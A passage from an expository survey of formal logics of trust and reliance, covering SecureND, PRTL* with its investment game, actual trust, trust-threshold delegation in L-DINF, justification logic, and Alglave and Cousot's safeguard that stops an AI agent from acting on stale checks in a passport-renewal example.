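3. **Write.** If Γ ⊢ Read(m) and Γ ⊢ Trust(m), then Γ ⊢ Write(m), and the agent can pass m on to others.
4. **Derive.** If Γ ⊢ Write(m), then Γ ⊢ m, and the agent can use m as a premise.

Suppose a ward computer's profile contains "drawer 3 holds only insulin". The message "drawer 5 is empty" passes the check, and the computer can reason from it. The message "drawer 3 holds morphine" fails the check.

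*A Calculus for Distrust and Mistrust* (Primiero 2016) introduced two responses to such a failure. In *distrust*, the agent rejects the message and keeps its profile. In *mistrust*, it removes as many of its old statements as it must to accept the message. The ward computer can either reject the report of morphine or delete its record of insulin. Herzig uses the same two words for attitudes towards another agent, with different meanings.

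The rules permit both responses. Primiero suggests choosing by rank, so that the highest-ranked agent always distrusts and an agent reading from a higher source always mistrusts. Doneda, Genco and Primiero (2025), in *A logic for reasoning about (negative) trust under uncertainty*, attach degrees of conviction to opinions. An agent gives up its own opinion if the conflicting one makes up a large enough share of the information that reaches it. They defend this with psychological evidence that people tend to believe what they hear often. That may describe people well, but a ward computer shouldn't delete a correct record just because a faulty sensor repeats its reading every second.

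Unlike Liau's operator, SecureND sets a condition that a message can fail, so it comes closer to a rule for when an agent *should* trust. But the condition is weak, because a false message can be consistent with everything the agent accepts. An agent that knows less trusts more messages, and one with an empty profile trusts any message that doesn't contradict itself.

### Is trust transitive?

Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. In Liau's logic, whether Alice then trusts Carol depends on an optional axiom called *transferability*. As Dastani and colleagues state it, if i believes that j trusts k on A, then i trusts k on A. This is very permissive, since i need not trust j at all.

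Suppose a user wants to install a photo viewer. The viewer needs an image decoder from a second repository (a store of software packages), and the decoder needs a compression library from a third. The user has chosen only the viewer, but an installer that treats trust as transitive will fetch all three packages. Boender, Primiero and Raimondi (2015), in *Minimizing Transitive Trust Threats in Software Management Systems*, warn that such a chain can open a back door into the user's system. They apply SecureND to the problem by interpreting "read" as looking up a package, "trust" as adding it to the installation profile without conflict, and "write" as installing it.

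Following the derivation that Primiero and Raimondi give for Alice, Bob and Carol, the installation goes like this:

1. The viewer passes the user's check, so Γ ⊢ Write(viewer).
2. The viewer's repository trusts the decoder, so viewer ⊢ Write(decoder).
3. Together these give only a conditional, Γ ⊢ viewer → Write(decoder).
4. To install the decoder, the user also needs Γ ⊢ viewer → Trust(decoder), which requires checking the decoder against the user's own profile.
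5. The library needs a further check of the same kind.

Trust is therefore not transitive in SecureND. Suppose the library conflicts with an older version that the user's backup program needs. The viewer and the decoder pass, but the library fails. The user can either distrust the library and do without the viewer, or mistrust the older version and lose the backup program.

The separate checks prevent packages from arriving unnoticed, but a malicious library that declares no conflicts will pass, so Boender and colleagues also try to reduce the number of packages that need trust. Their algorithm counts the trust steps in each possible installation and picks the one with the fewest. This is a sensible default, although one package from an unknown author may be more dangerous than three from a well-run project.

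Trust can pass along a chain if the truster trusts the middle agent as a judge of sources. Suppose Alice believes that whatever Bob reports about Carol's reliability is true, and Bob reports that whatever Carol says about A is true. Then Alice believes that whatever Carol says about A is true, which is trust in Carol's validity about A. Leturc and Bonnet point out that trust in Bob's sincerity is not enough, because he may be sincere but wrong about Carol. In the software case, the user would have to trust the viewer's developers to vet other people's code, which is a different skill from writing a good viewer. Systems that assign numbers to trust usually also discount such second-hand opinions.

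### Where the first trust comes from

Each of these logics relies on trust, beliefs or information that the agent must already have. Liau's logic takes the truster's trust in the source as given. Demolombe defines trust as a belief that the source is sincere or competent, and that belief needs grounds. The test question that Dastani and colleagues use works only if the agent already knows the right answer, and SecureND needs an initial profile to check messages against. If a ward computer's initial profile wrongly lists insulin in a drawer that holds morphine, the computer can follow the rules correctly and still reject the pharmacist's correction.

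## Degrees of trust in an autonomous agent, computed from a model

Most of the logics so far treat trust as all or nothing. But people often trust to a degree, and how much trust is enough depends on what they stand to lose. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes PRTL* ("probabilistic rational temporal logic"), in which a program can calculate how far one agent trusts another from a mathematical model of both. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed the logic further in a longer paper with the same title. PRTL* takes competence and disposition from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and gives each its own number, which partly answers Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection that a single probability doesn't show why a trustee might fail.

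### The investment game

The running example in both papers is a two-player game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who then turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. Bob can share the 40 dollars equally or keep it all. If both players care only about money, Bob will keep everything, and Alice, who can foresee this, won't invest. In experiments, however, most people invest.

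The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, who supplied the example, explains this by putting a price on trust. Bob gains the equivalent of 5 dollars if he earns Alice's trust by sharing, and loses 20 if he forfeits it. Sharing is then worth 25 dollars to Bob and keeping is worth 20, so he shares, and Alice does well to invest. PRTL* can reach the same outcome without changing the payoffs, by modelling what the players believe about each other. The model has four parts:

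1. A game with chance. The game moves from state to state, and the players' actions determine the probability of each next state.
2. Partial observation. Each player sees only part of the state. Bob sees that Alice has invested, but not why.
3. Goals and intentions. A player can have several goals but only one intention at a time, and the intention determines how the player acts. Both can change during the game.
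4. Preference functions. These are probabilities that describe what each player expects of the other's goals and intentions before seeing any evidence.

Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence. In the longer paper, Alice may be an active investor, who invests with probability 0.9, or a passive one, who invests with probability 0.3. Bob starts with a belief of 2/3 that she is active. If she invests, his belief rises to

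(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7.

If Bob is an "investor", whose goal is long-term profit, he intends to share when his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7. His initial belief of 2/3 is too low, but Alice's investment raises it to 6/7, which is enough. If he is an "opportunist", who wants a quick profit, he intends to keep the money whatever he believes.

### Competence trust and disposition trust

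The definitions use two sets of intentions. The *available* intentions are all those that the trustee could adopt, including ones it never would. The *possible* intentions are those that it may really adopt, given its goals and what has happened so far. Let h stand for any course of events that fits what the truster has seen, and b(h) for the truster's belief that h is what happened. Then:

- Competence trust = Σ<sub>h</sub> b(h) × (the highest probability of success under any available intention)
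- Disposition trust = Σ<sub>h</sub> b(h) × (the lowest probability of success under any possible intention)

Competence trust measures how well the trustee could do if it chose the best intention for the task. Disposition trust measures how well it will do at worst.

As a numerical example of the game, suppose success means that Bob shares the money once he has it. Bob can adopt a generous intention, under which he shares with probability 0.9, or a grasping one, under which he shares with probability 0.1. An investor will adopt only the generous intention, and an opportunist only the grasping one. Alice believes with probability 0.8 that Bob is an investor.

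| | Bob the investor | Bob the opportunist | Alice's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Best available intention | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Worst possible intention | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |

Alice's competence trust is 0.9 and her disposition trust is 0.74. Huang and Kwiatkowska let her invest only if her disposition trust is at least 0.7, which they write as

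DT<sup>≥0.7</sup><sub>Alice,Bob</sub> sharing<sub>Bob</sub>.

The formula is true here, so Alice invests. The threshold is conservative, since an investment pays 20 dollars if Bob shares and nothing if he doesn't, and she comes out ahead on average whenever the probability of sharing is above 0.5.

Assuming Bob's goal stays the same from round to round, his actions change Alice's belief and trust. If he shares in the first round, her belief that he is an investor rises to 0.97 and her disposition trust to 0.88. If he keeps the money, her belief falls to 0.31 and her trust to 0.35. Sharing once after that would bring her trust back to exactly 0.74, because sharing is nine times as probable from an investor as from an opportunist, and keeping is nine times as probable from an opportunist as from an investor. But under her rule Alice no longer invests, so Bob has no money to share. Since even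 an investor keeps the money one time in ten, a threshold can make distrust permanent after one unlucky round.

Disposition trust is also very sensitive to rare intentions. Suppose an investor adopts the grasping intention one time in a hundred. His worst possible intention now succeeds with probability 0.1, so Alice's disposition trust drops from 0.74 to 0.1, although Bob's behaviour has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give each agent few possible intentions, ideally just one. When there are several, disposition trust is in effect a range, because the logic uses the lowest probability to test whether trust is *at least* some value and the highest to test whether it is *below* that value. With the occasionally grasping investor, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.74, so the claims that Alice's trust is at least 0.7 and that it is below 0.7 are both false.

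### Trusting more than one believes

The longer paper itself raises a doubt about disposition trust. Alice can't observe Bob's intentions, yet the definition uses the intentions Bob may actually adopt, regardless of what she thinks they are.

In the paper's version of the game, Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She expects an investor to share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never to share, so her belief that Bob will share is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. But once Alice has invested, Bob is actually certain to share if he is an investor, because his belief that she is active is then 6/7. Her disposition trust is therefore 1/2. Alice trusts Bob to share to a higher degree than she believes he will, which is hard to make sense of if trust is one of her attitudes.

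Huang and colleagues suggest an alternative that averages over the intentions Alice expects of Bob. This removes the oddity and treats rare intentions more sensibly, since the occasionally grasping investor would lower her trust only from 0.74 to 0.73. However, disposition trust in the paper's example would then be 3/8, the same as Alice's belief that Bob will share. Oliver Williamson's complaint that "trust" is a redundant word for a calculated risk would apply again, although competence trust would remain a separate quantity. Huang and colleagues keep the original definition for simplicity.

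### Overtrust as a formula

Huang and Kwiatkowska cite a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla driver relied too heavily on the car's Autopilot, as an example of overtrust. To express overtrust in PRTL*, they compare the truster's trust with an outside standard. Suppose that an agency has studied Bob's investment record and given him a trust value of q. Alice overtrusts him if this formula is true:

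DT<sup>>q</sup><sub>Alice,Bob</sub> investor<sub>Bob</sub>

A similar formula works for sharing. If the agency's value for Bob's willingness to share is 0.6, Alice's disposition trust of 0.74 counts as overtrust, even though it exceeds her threshold of 0.7. The logic can also express predictions about trust, for example that Alice will almost certainly trust Bob to at least degree q at some point.

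Unlike the definitions based on belief alone, the overtrust formula gives a condition that trust can fail to meet. But this standard is only as good as the agency's value. If Alice is Bob's business partner and has seen accounts that the agency hasn't, her higher trust may be more accurate than the agency's value, but the formula will still classify it as overtrust.

### What a program can check

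Model checking for the whole of PRTL* is *undecidable*, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. This holds even for formulas about one agent's beliefs. For example, one might ask whether any course of events would raise Alice's belief to 0.7. A game can go on indefinitely, and her belief may take a new value after every move, so a program that has searched a million moves without success can't conclude that the answer is no. Huang and colleagues prove undecidability from a known result about probabilistic automata, machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No program can always determine whether some string gives such a machine at least a stated probability of finishing in an accepting state.

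The authors therefore look for fragments of the logic that a program can handle:

| Fragment | Cost of model checking | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL*) | PSPACE-hard, and in EXPTIME | The operators "always" and "until", so that formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Long-run (PRTL*<sub>1</sub>) | PSPACE-complete | Beliefs about beliefs, formulas about more than one agent's trust, and the probability that trust will arise |
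| Certainty only (PQRTL*<sub>1</sub>) | Polynomial time | Every degree of trust below 1, and all but one pattern of formula |

EXPTIME means that the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The 2019 paper restricts the long-run fragment in two further ways. The players' goals and intentions must not depend on their beliefs, so Alice can't use her trust in Bob to decide whether to invest. An agent's degree of trust must also stay the same while the agent considers the same states possible, which rules out much of the gradual learning that makes the model interesting.

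The polynomial-time fragment covers only a narrow range of properties. It can test whether, whenever the robot has delivered a dose, there is at least a 99% chance that the nurse will eventually be certain of it, but it can't test whether the nurse's trust exceeds 0.7. Questions like Alice's therefore need the bounded fragment, which Huang and colleagues also consider the most practical basis for a software tool. They had not yet built one in 2019.

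### Where the numbers come from

Before a program can calculate degrees of trust, someone has to specify the states, the actions and their probabilities, what each agent can see, which goals and intentions it may have, and what it initially expects of the others. Much of this is feasible for a hospital delivery robot, because the hospital can estimate from its records how often the lift is out of order, and the manufacturer knows the control programs that serve as the robot's intentions.

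People are harder to model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the preference functions could reflect past experience, personal preferences and social norms, and that equal probabilities can be used when there is no information. They also cite research that uses sensors to estimate a person's trust in a machine from brain activity and the electrical properties of the skin.

These choices can determine whether Alice invests. Her disposition trust reaches 0.7 only if her belief that Bob is an investor is at least 0.75. With the belief of 0.8 she invests, and with equal probabilities her trust is 0.5 and she doesn't. Both initial beliefs are allowed, because Bayes' rule determines only how she must update her beliefs on evidence. PRTL* therefore prescribes more than the earlier belief-based logics, since Alice would break the rule if she saw Bob keep the money and still trusted him as much as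 before. But it doesn't require her to have any basis for her initial trust.

Evidence can make up for a poor initial degree of trust. Whether Alice's trust in Bob starts at 0.5 or 0.8, it will be about 0.90 after he shares three times in a row. More evidence doesn't correct a poor model in the same way. If Bob shares exactly half the time, he fits neither of the two possibilities Alice considers, so however long she watches, her trust will swing towards 0.9 after a run of sharing and towards 0.1 after a run of keeping.

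### Verifying what an agent can do now

A delivery vehicle may have a perfect record and a nearly flat battery. Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, use this example to argue that a truster should verify what an agent can achieve in its present situation. They call trust that comes from a record *typical* trust and trust that comes from present ability *actual* trust. They define actual trust without probabilities. Agent i trusts a group of agents to bring about φ if:

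- in every state that i can't distinguish from the actual one, the group has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever everyone else does; and
- φ is one of the goals that all members of the group intend to achieve.

Suppose a hospital robot needs a 20% charge to reach the ward. If its screen shows 60%, a nurse can rule out every state in which the battery is too low, and so can trust the robot. If the screen is broken, the nurse can't rule those states out and doesn't trust the robot, even if the battery is full.

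The definition requires knowledge, and an agent can only know what is true. The actual state is always among the states the agent considers possible, so the first condition must hold there too, and anyone who trusts the robot is right that it can do the job. In Herzig's minimal logic, by contrast, one agent could trust another to close a window when the other wasn't trying to. Actual trust therefore comes closer to describing when an agent *should* trust, at least with regard to ability.

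The first condition has a gap, because the action that succeeds may differ from state to state. Suppose the robot has to open a door with one of two codes and doesn't know which is correct. In each state one of the codes works, so the robot meets the condition, even though it may well choose the wrong code. Akintunde and colleagues mention a stricter notion that also requires the agent to know which strategy will succeed, but they leave it out of their account.

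Because of the second condition, adding a member to a group can end trust in it, even though it never reduces what the group is able to do. If two robots intend to clear a corridor and a third that intends to keep it blocked joins them, clearing the corridor is no longer a goal they all share. However, intentions here are fixed and publicly declared, so an agent that declares a false intention will pass the test.

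Requiring success "whatever everyone else does" is too strict for most real tasks. Any visitor could stop a robot by standing in front of it, so under this requirement a nurse could hardly ever trust one to reach the ward. PRTL* can instead give such an obstruction a small probability. The definition also covers only a single step. Longer strategies and tests with model-checking software are left to future work.

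A truster also cannot ignore the record entirely. Akintunde and colleagues accept that it can help to narrow down the candidates. More basically, a truster can know that a 20% charge is enough to reach the ward only if somebody has measured how much charge the robot used on earlier trips.

### Letting trust decide who acts

A degree of trust doesn't by itself determine what a system should do. Costantini and Pitoni (2026), in *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, add rules for this to L-DINF, an existing logic for groups of cooperating agents. An *evaluator* gives each agent one of five levels of trust, from very low to very high. A separate *policy authority* sets thresholds for each action, including a blocking threshold and a higher autonomy threshold. These two thresholds determine one of three outcomes:

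| Trust in the agent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At or above the autonomy threshold | The agent may act alone |
| Between the two thresholds | The agent must delegate the action |
| At or below the blocking threshold | The system blocks the action |

In their example, a security team learns from a sensor that an intruder has compromised a computer, and someone has to isolate the machine. The autonomy threshold for this action is "very high" and the blocking threshold is "low". A junior analyst has the skill and authority to do it, but must delegate because their trust level is only "medium".

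Another group can then lend the team a senior responder if the team's own trust in the responder reaches a third threshold, here "high". The evaluator's trust in the responder is "very high", so the responder may act alone. The responder chooses to restrict the computer's network access, which serves the same purpose with less disruption. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold to "medium", the system would block the junior analyst altogether.

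This arrangement makes decisions easy to explain. An analyst who objects to having to delegate can see whether the reason is the evaluator's rating or the authority's threshold, and can challenge the right person. The middle outcome is also useful, since many systems can only permit or forbid an action.

However, an evaluator gives each agent a single level in any given situation, whatever the act. As Herzig points out, one may trust a physician to treat flu but not to repair a car. If one analyst is better at isolating computers and another at recovering files, the evaluator can't rate each higher for their own speciality. The system can distinguish between an analyst's tasks only by barring them from one entirely, treating them as unable or unauthorised to do it.

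The logic also uses "intends" in an unusual sense. An agent counts as intending an action whenever it is able to perform it and its trust level reaches the threshold for intentions. The junior analyst would therefore "intend" to isolate the computer even if they had never thought of doing it. "May intend" would be a better reading.

PRTL* calculates a degree of trust and leaves the threshold to the user, whereas the extended L-DINF includes the thresholds but takes the trust levels as given. Costantini and Pitoni designed it this way so that users can combine the logic with any method of assessing trust. But if an evaluator rates the junior analyst "very high" without having looked at any of the analyst's work, the logic still permits the analyst to isolate the computer without help.

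## Reliance that requires evidence, and evidence that is still current

In most of the logics described so far, an agent can trust without evidence, because an operator such as "agent i believes that" leaves out the agent's reasons. *Justification logic* includes those reasons in its formulas. The formula j : A means that j is evidence for A, where j might name a test report, a digital signature or a proof.

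Once evidence has a name, one can combine it. Suppose a user has downloaded a program. Let k be a record showing that the file's signature is valid, and let j be evidence that a file with a valid signature comes from the publisher. The *application* rule puts them together:

from j : (A → B) and k : A, infer jk : B

Here jk is evidence that the file comes from the publisher. If somebody later discredits the signature record k, one can tell from the name jk that this conclusion needs rechecking. A rule called *factivity* lets one infer A from j : A. Another rule provides evidence about evidence. It lets one infer !j : (j : A) from j : A, where !j stands for the result of checking j.

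### One program, two copies

Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, uses justification logic to define trust in a program to do a given task. Agent a trusts program t for the task described by A if a knows that some j justifies A, where A has to mention t:

from K<sub>a</sub>(j : A), infer T<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup> A

K<sub>a</sub> means "a knows that", and T<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup> A means "a trusts t with respect to A". The conclusion leaves out j, so it records that evidence exists but not which evidence.

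The theory has to handle a user who trusts software from the official website (o) but not a pirated copy (p), although their code is identical. The user knows that an audit j justifies "o is safe" but doesn't know that o = p.

In ordinary logic, if o and p name the same thing, whatever is true of o is true of p. Genco doesn't allow one name to replace the other inside K<sub>a</sub> or j : A, so the user can trust o to be safe without trusting p. In terms of possible worlds, the user can't rule out a world in which o and p are different programs and nobody has any evidence that p is safe.

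Genco also wants trust to be able to differ when the identity is *provable*, since a proof that the user has never seen may do nothing for the user's trust. This means dropping a rule that some justification logics have, *necessitation* for justifications: if A is provable, then some j justifies A. With that rule, the user would have to trust the pirated copy:

1. Suppose o = p is provable. By necessitation, some k justifies it, and k : (o = p) is provable too.
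2. Agents in this logic know everything provable, so the user knows that k : (o = p).
3. The user also knows that j : (o is safe).
4. The logic allows an exchange of names inside j : A when the identity itself has evidence. From k : (o = p) and j : (o is safe), one may infer j : (p is safe).
5. The user can make this inference, so the user knows that j : (p is safe) and therefore trusts p.

Without necessitation for justifications, the argument stops at step 1.

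Genco keeps the matching rule for knowledge, which step 2 uses. As a result, if o = p is provable, the user knows that o = p and so knows that p is safe, but may still not trust p to be safe. This is odd, because most people would think that knowing a program is safe is enough to trust it. Weakening knowledge in the same way would remove the oddity, but would require neighbourhood models like Liau's, which Genco avoids to keep the semantics simple.

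Dropping the rule also makes evidence sensitive to wording in a way few people would want. Genco shows with a small model that j can justify "P and Q" when nothing justifies "Q and P". A certificate that a program is safe and fast is then not evidence that it is fast and safe, unless there is separate evidence that the second claim follows from the first.

Trust carries over from one name to another if the truster trusts that both names refer to the same thing. In Genco's example, Alice organises both far-left political meetings and tea parties for readers of Victorian love novels, and doesn't want the tea-party guests to see advertisements for the meetings. She trusts advertising service s, on one social network, to pick the right audience. Service t, on another network, runs the same software, but she doesn't know that and doesn't trust it. She then experiments with service u, on a third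 network, compares it with s, and comes to trust that u is the same program as s. We can then derive in the logic that she trusts u to pick good audiences, using the evidence that s = u and the evidence that s picks good audiences, but we can't derive the same for t.

### Is inconclusive evidence enough?

The rules of the logic are stricter than Genco's comparison of justifications with the evidence at a trial, which may fall short of proof. If a trusts t to be safe, then a knows that some x justifies "t is safe". Whatever an agent knows is true, so x does justify this claim, and by factivity t is safe. So no agent in this logic can trust an unsafe program to be safe. If an audit overlooks a flaw, it was never a justification in the formal sense, and the users who relied on it never trusted the program. Alice's tests raise the same difficulty. They can show that u behaves like s on the cases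 she tried, but her trust that u = s implies that u and s are the same program.

One could drop factivity to fit the comparison with a trial. Trust could then be mistaken, as it can in life, but it would also be too easy to establish. This logic does not grade justifications by strength, so one favourable review would count for as much as ten thousand tests. There could also be a justification j for "p is safe" and another, k, for "p is not safe", and a user who knew of both would trust p to be safe and also trust it to be unsafe. Courts deal with these problems by setting a standard of proof and hearing the other side. A rule about when one *should* trust likewise has to specify how much evidence is enough for the stakes and what happens when a doubt defeats a justification, but Genco's logic specifies neither.

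The definition also requires little of the truster. For Genco, an agent "knows" something if the agent believes it and it is true, even if the agent has no reason for the belief. A user who correctly guesses that an audit exists and shows the program to be safe therefore trusts the program. This is still stricter than a definition based on belief alone, because an optimist can't trust a program that has no evidence behind it, but the user need not have looked at that evidence.

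### A check that outlives its draft

With the pirated copy, a user has two names for one program, but an AI agent can easily have one name for two different things. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an agent that helps a user called Oma renew her UK passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the message "passed", which is true of the draft the agent checked, but "the current draft" now refers to the edited version.

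Their title comes from René Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". Likewise, a message that a draft has passed is not the fact that it has passed, nor is it permission to submit the draft. The logics of trusted reports would miss the error of treating the message as either one, because the message came from a competent checker and contradicts none of the agent's beliefs.

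Alglave and Cousot define when an AI system may use a message and act on it, and call this *justified reliance*. Their conditions apply to what the system does and don't refer to any attitude of trust. The *context* is the set of messages chosen for one call to a component such as a language model, and the *trace* is the log of recorded events. The context may omit or summarise events, so the checks on whether evidence is current use the trace.

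### Three knowledge bases, four statuses

A *knowledge base* here consists of facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them. There are three:

| Knowledge base | Contents | In the passport example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal (K<sub>U</sub>) | The facts and rules that the application accepts about its domain | A draft is ready if its picture is acceptable, its form is complete and the user has confirmed it |
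| Source-derived (K<sub>S</sub>) | Facts extracted from documents, files and tool results, and what follows from them | The form checker's result for the first draft |
| Effective (K<sub>E</sub>) | The messages in the current context, and what the system derives from them | The message "passed" |

The universal base is the standard for judging reliance, and the running system need not possess it. The other two can contain mistakes.

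A knowledge base may support a claim, its negation, both or neither. Every claim therefore has one of four statuses, a scheme that comes from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn:

| Status | Supports the claim? | Supports its negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Justified only (+) | yes | no |
| Refuted only (−) | no | yes |
| Both (±) | yes | yes |
| Neither (?) | no | no |

After Oma's edit, the status of "the new draft is ready" is "neither". No check has failed, so the claim is not refuted, but the system has no grounds to assert it either.

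### When a claim is reliable

Suppose the system sends a message m and thereby asserts a claim c. The message stands for a *source item*, such as a checker's recorded result. The claim is reliable if:

- m has the status + in the effective base;
- c has the status + in the universal base;
- the source item has the status + in the source-derived base; and
- the source item supports c in particular.

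To test the definition, Alglave and Cousot put a faulty rule into the effective base. It derives "the new draft is ready" from checks on the old draft, as a component that confuses the two might. The results are:

| Claim | K<sub>E</sub> | K<sub>S</sub> | K<sub>U</sub> | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old draft is ready | + | + | + | yes |
| The new draft is ready | + | ? | ? | no |

The example also includes a neural component that may return either message for the same context. The safeguard lets the first through and blocks the second. It doesn't depend on how the component works, which is useful with language models, whose outputs vary from call to call.

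The support condition deals with information that an application has thrown away. Suppose the app stores a clear scan of the old passport and a blurred one as the same thumbnail. A message that refers to the thumbnail could then mean that either scan is usable. If only the clear scan produced the thumbnail, the source supports only the claim about the clear scan. Storing the two together can even create a contradiction when the facts are consistent. If the clear scan is usable and the blurred one isn't, the thumbnail counts as both usable and unusable.

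### Current evidence, authority and effect

A reliable claim doesn't yet give the system permission to act. Before it carries out a proposed event, a *safeguard* runs five checks:

1. **Validity.** Every claim that the event's message asserts is reliable.
2. **Required claims.** The context supplies a reliable message for every claim that the specification demands at this point.
3. **Current witnesses.** Every claim that needs evidence has a *witness*, an earlier event in the trace that established it, and no later event has invalidated that witness.
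4. **Authority.** The trace contains the permissions that the event needs.
5. **Actuation.** The change to the world is the one that the event requests, and the specification permits it.

In the passport example, the events run as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Oma chooses a UK renewal |
| 1 | The picture check passes |
| 2 | The form check passes |
| 3 | Oma confirms the draft |
| 5 | The agent asks to mark the draft ready, and the safeguard accepts |
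| 6 | Oma edits the form |
| 7 | A service records the edit |
| 9 | The agent asks to mark the new draft ready, citing the events at times 0 to 3 |

The safeguard rejects the last request because the edit has made the form check stale. It could equally have rejected it because Oma hasn't confirmed the new draft, or because nothing supports the claim that the draft is ready. The new picture is acceptable, but no recorded check established that, so the agent needs a new picture check as well as a new form check and a new confirmation.

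Evidence expires here when something relevant changes, regardless of its age, so a year-old check can still be current and a check from a second ago may already be stale. This suits edited documents better than a photograph that has to be recent, for which the application would need to record an event when the time limit passes or else change its accepted facts. The system does not need to delete an expired result, because it is still true of the old draft and only stops being evidence for the next step.

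The authority check is weaker than the check on witnesses. It tests whether the trace contains a permission, and its definition does not cover a permission that the user later withdraws. The specification has to cover that case, for instance by requiring a fresh permission. (In the passport example, Oma's confirmation is also a witness, so withdrawing it would make it stale.) The check also cannot establish whether Oma read the draft before confirming it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that oversight which asks only for approval is open to rubber-stamping, and proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have been different.

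### What the safeguard guarantees

Alglave and Cousot prove a theorem about *guarded runs*, meaning runs of the system in which the safeguard has to accept each event that the system controls. The application also has a policy, which lays down the events that it allows. Every guarded run obeys the policy if:

- whatever the safeguard accepts really does pass the five checks;
- whatever passes the five checks is something the policy allows; and
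- the event records match what the components actually did.

The proof uses the fact that a run can first break the policy only at an event the system controls, so the safeguard always has a chance to prevent the violation. The system does not control Oma's own actions.

Most of the work in applying the theorem is establishing the second premise. If the policy forbids submitting a form at night and none of the checks covers the time, the premise is false and the guarantee does not hold. The theorem also covers only safety, so a safeguard that rejected everything, and so kept Oma from ever getting her passport, would still satisfy it.

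### What the safeguard has to see

The five checks refer to the state of the world, but a real safeguard knows the world only through services that observe it. Suppose Oma edits the form just before the agent marks it ready, and nothing has recorded the edit. There are two possibilities, and two services that might help:

| World | Output of the readiness service | Output of the edit observer | Right decision |
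|---|---|---|---|
| Oma has not edited the draft | nothing | nothing | accept |
| Oma has edited the draft | nothing | an edit | reject |

A safeguard that uses only the readiness service cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it must either accept in both and sometimes mark the wrong draft ready, or reject in both and sometimes block a good one. Adding the edit observer lets the safeguard distinguish them.

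The general theorem is that a safeguard can accept every acceptable event and no others exactly when any two possible worlds that produce the same observations call for the same decision. If some such worlds call for different decisions, the most permissive safe policy is to accept an event only if it would be acceptable in every world that fits the observations. A rejected event may therefore still have been acceptable, and a reason given for rejecting it is justified only if it holds in all of those worlds.

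This is probably the paper's most useful result for AI agents. A more capable language model wouldn't solve Oma's problem, because no reasoning about the log can reveal an edit that isn't in it. The developer has to add a service that detects edits.

Choosing the services can be hard. Given tables of the possible worlds and of what each service would observe, a program can easily test whether a particular set of services is sufficient by comparing each acceptable world with each unacceptable one. But deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k services exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This holds even if each service returns only yes or no and there is just one unacceptable world. The problem is a form of Set Cover, in which each service covers the pairs of acceptable and unacceptable worlds that it tells apart, and the developer has to cover every such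 pair.

### How much an application may forget

Applications also discard information by design, as when the passport app reduces two scans to one thumbnail. Merging two claims can connect rules that were separate. Suppose one rule makes any picture the app has observed a "candidate", and another makes any "checked" picture usable. If the interface stores "candidate" and "checked" as the single status "picture present", every picture the app has observed becomes usable, even if nobody has checked it.

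Other merges are harmless. If two checks each establish that a picture is usable, the app can record both as "checked", as long as no later step depends on which check it was. Alglave and Cousot prove that once a developer has listed the claims that matter and the permitted merges, there is a unique coarsest representation that preserves the exact status of every listed claim, whatever facts the system starts from.

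How hard the representation is to find depends on the rules. If every rule has at most one premise, a program can construct it in polynomial time. With two premises per rule, deciding whether the app may merge a single pair of claims is coNP-complete, even when the rules contain no circles. The passport rule has three premises: the picture, the form and the confirmation. The general method examines every possible set of starting facts, about a million sets for 20 claims and more than 10<sup>18</sup> for 60, so it is practical only for small domains.

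### What the application must supply

The framework relies on the application to supply the accepted facts and rules, what each message means and which claims the system asserts with it, which sources support which claims, how the system selects its context, what invalidates what, the permissions and the policy. It can't verify any of these inputs. If a developer forgets to specify that replacing the picture invalidates the picture check, the safeguard will keep treating the old check as current.

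The universal base is the hardest of these to supply. In the worked example, it simply contains the fact that the old draft's picture is acceptable. A real application would have to establish that fact, which is the purpose of the picture check. Requiring trust to match actual trustworthiness poses a similar difficulty, since both conditions refer to something the system may have no independent way to know.

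Alglave and Cousot partly meet it by allowing bounds. A lower base contains only what the domain certainly justifies, and an upper base contains everything it might justify. A claim passes if the lower base supports it and the upper base doesn't support its negation. The safeguard may not accept an event based on claims that the bounds leave unresolved. The application still has to show that the bounds are correct.

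### What Lean, Z3 and the tests checked

Alglave and Cousot encoded their theorems, including the one about the coarsest representation, in the proof checker Lean, which verified the encodings. The fast algorithm for rules with one premise and the hardness result for rules with two have only proofs on paper.

They checked the passport example separately with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Z3 confirmed 110 judgments, verdicts and reasons for rejection by showing that the negation of each was inconsistent with the example's 67,674 axioms. When they deleted the statement that the edit invalidates the form check, exactly the three judgments that depend on it failed. Nobody has mechanically checked that the encoding matches the paper's text.

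There is also a working software library, which in one test exported a confirmed draft as a PDF and refused to export a draft that had changed since its confirmation. The changed draft failed two checks, so the refusal can't be credited to the check on current evidence alone. A further test used three valid and five invalid cases. Checking only permissions and the accuracy of the records stopped one invalid case, while the full set of checks stopped all five and let the valid ones through. But removing any one of the safeguard's five checks still let no invalid case through, so the test doesn't show that each check is necessary.

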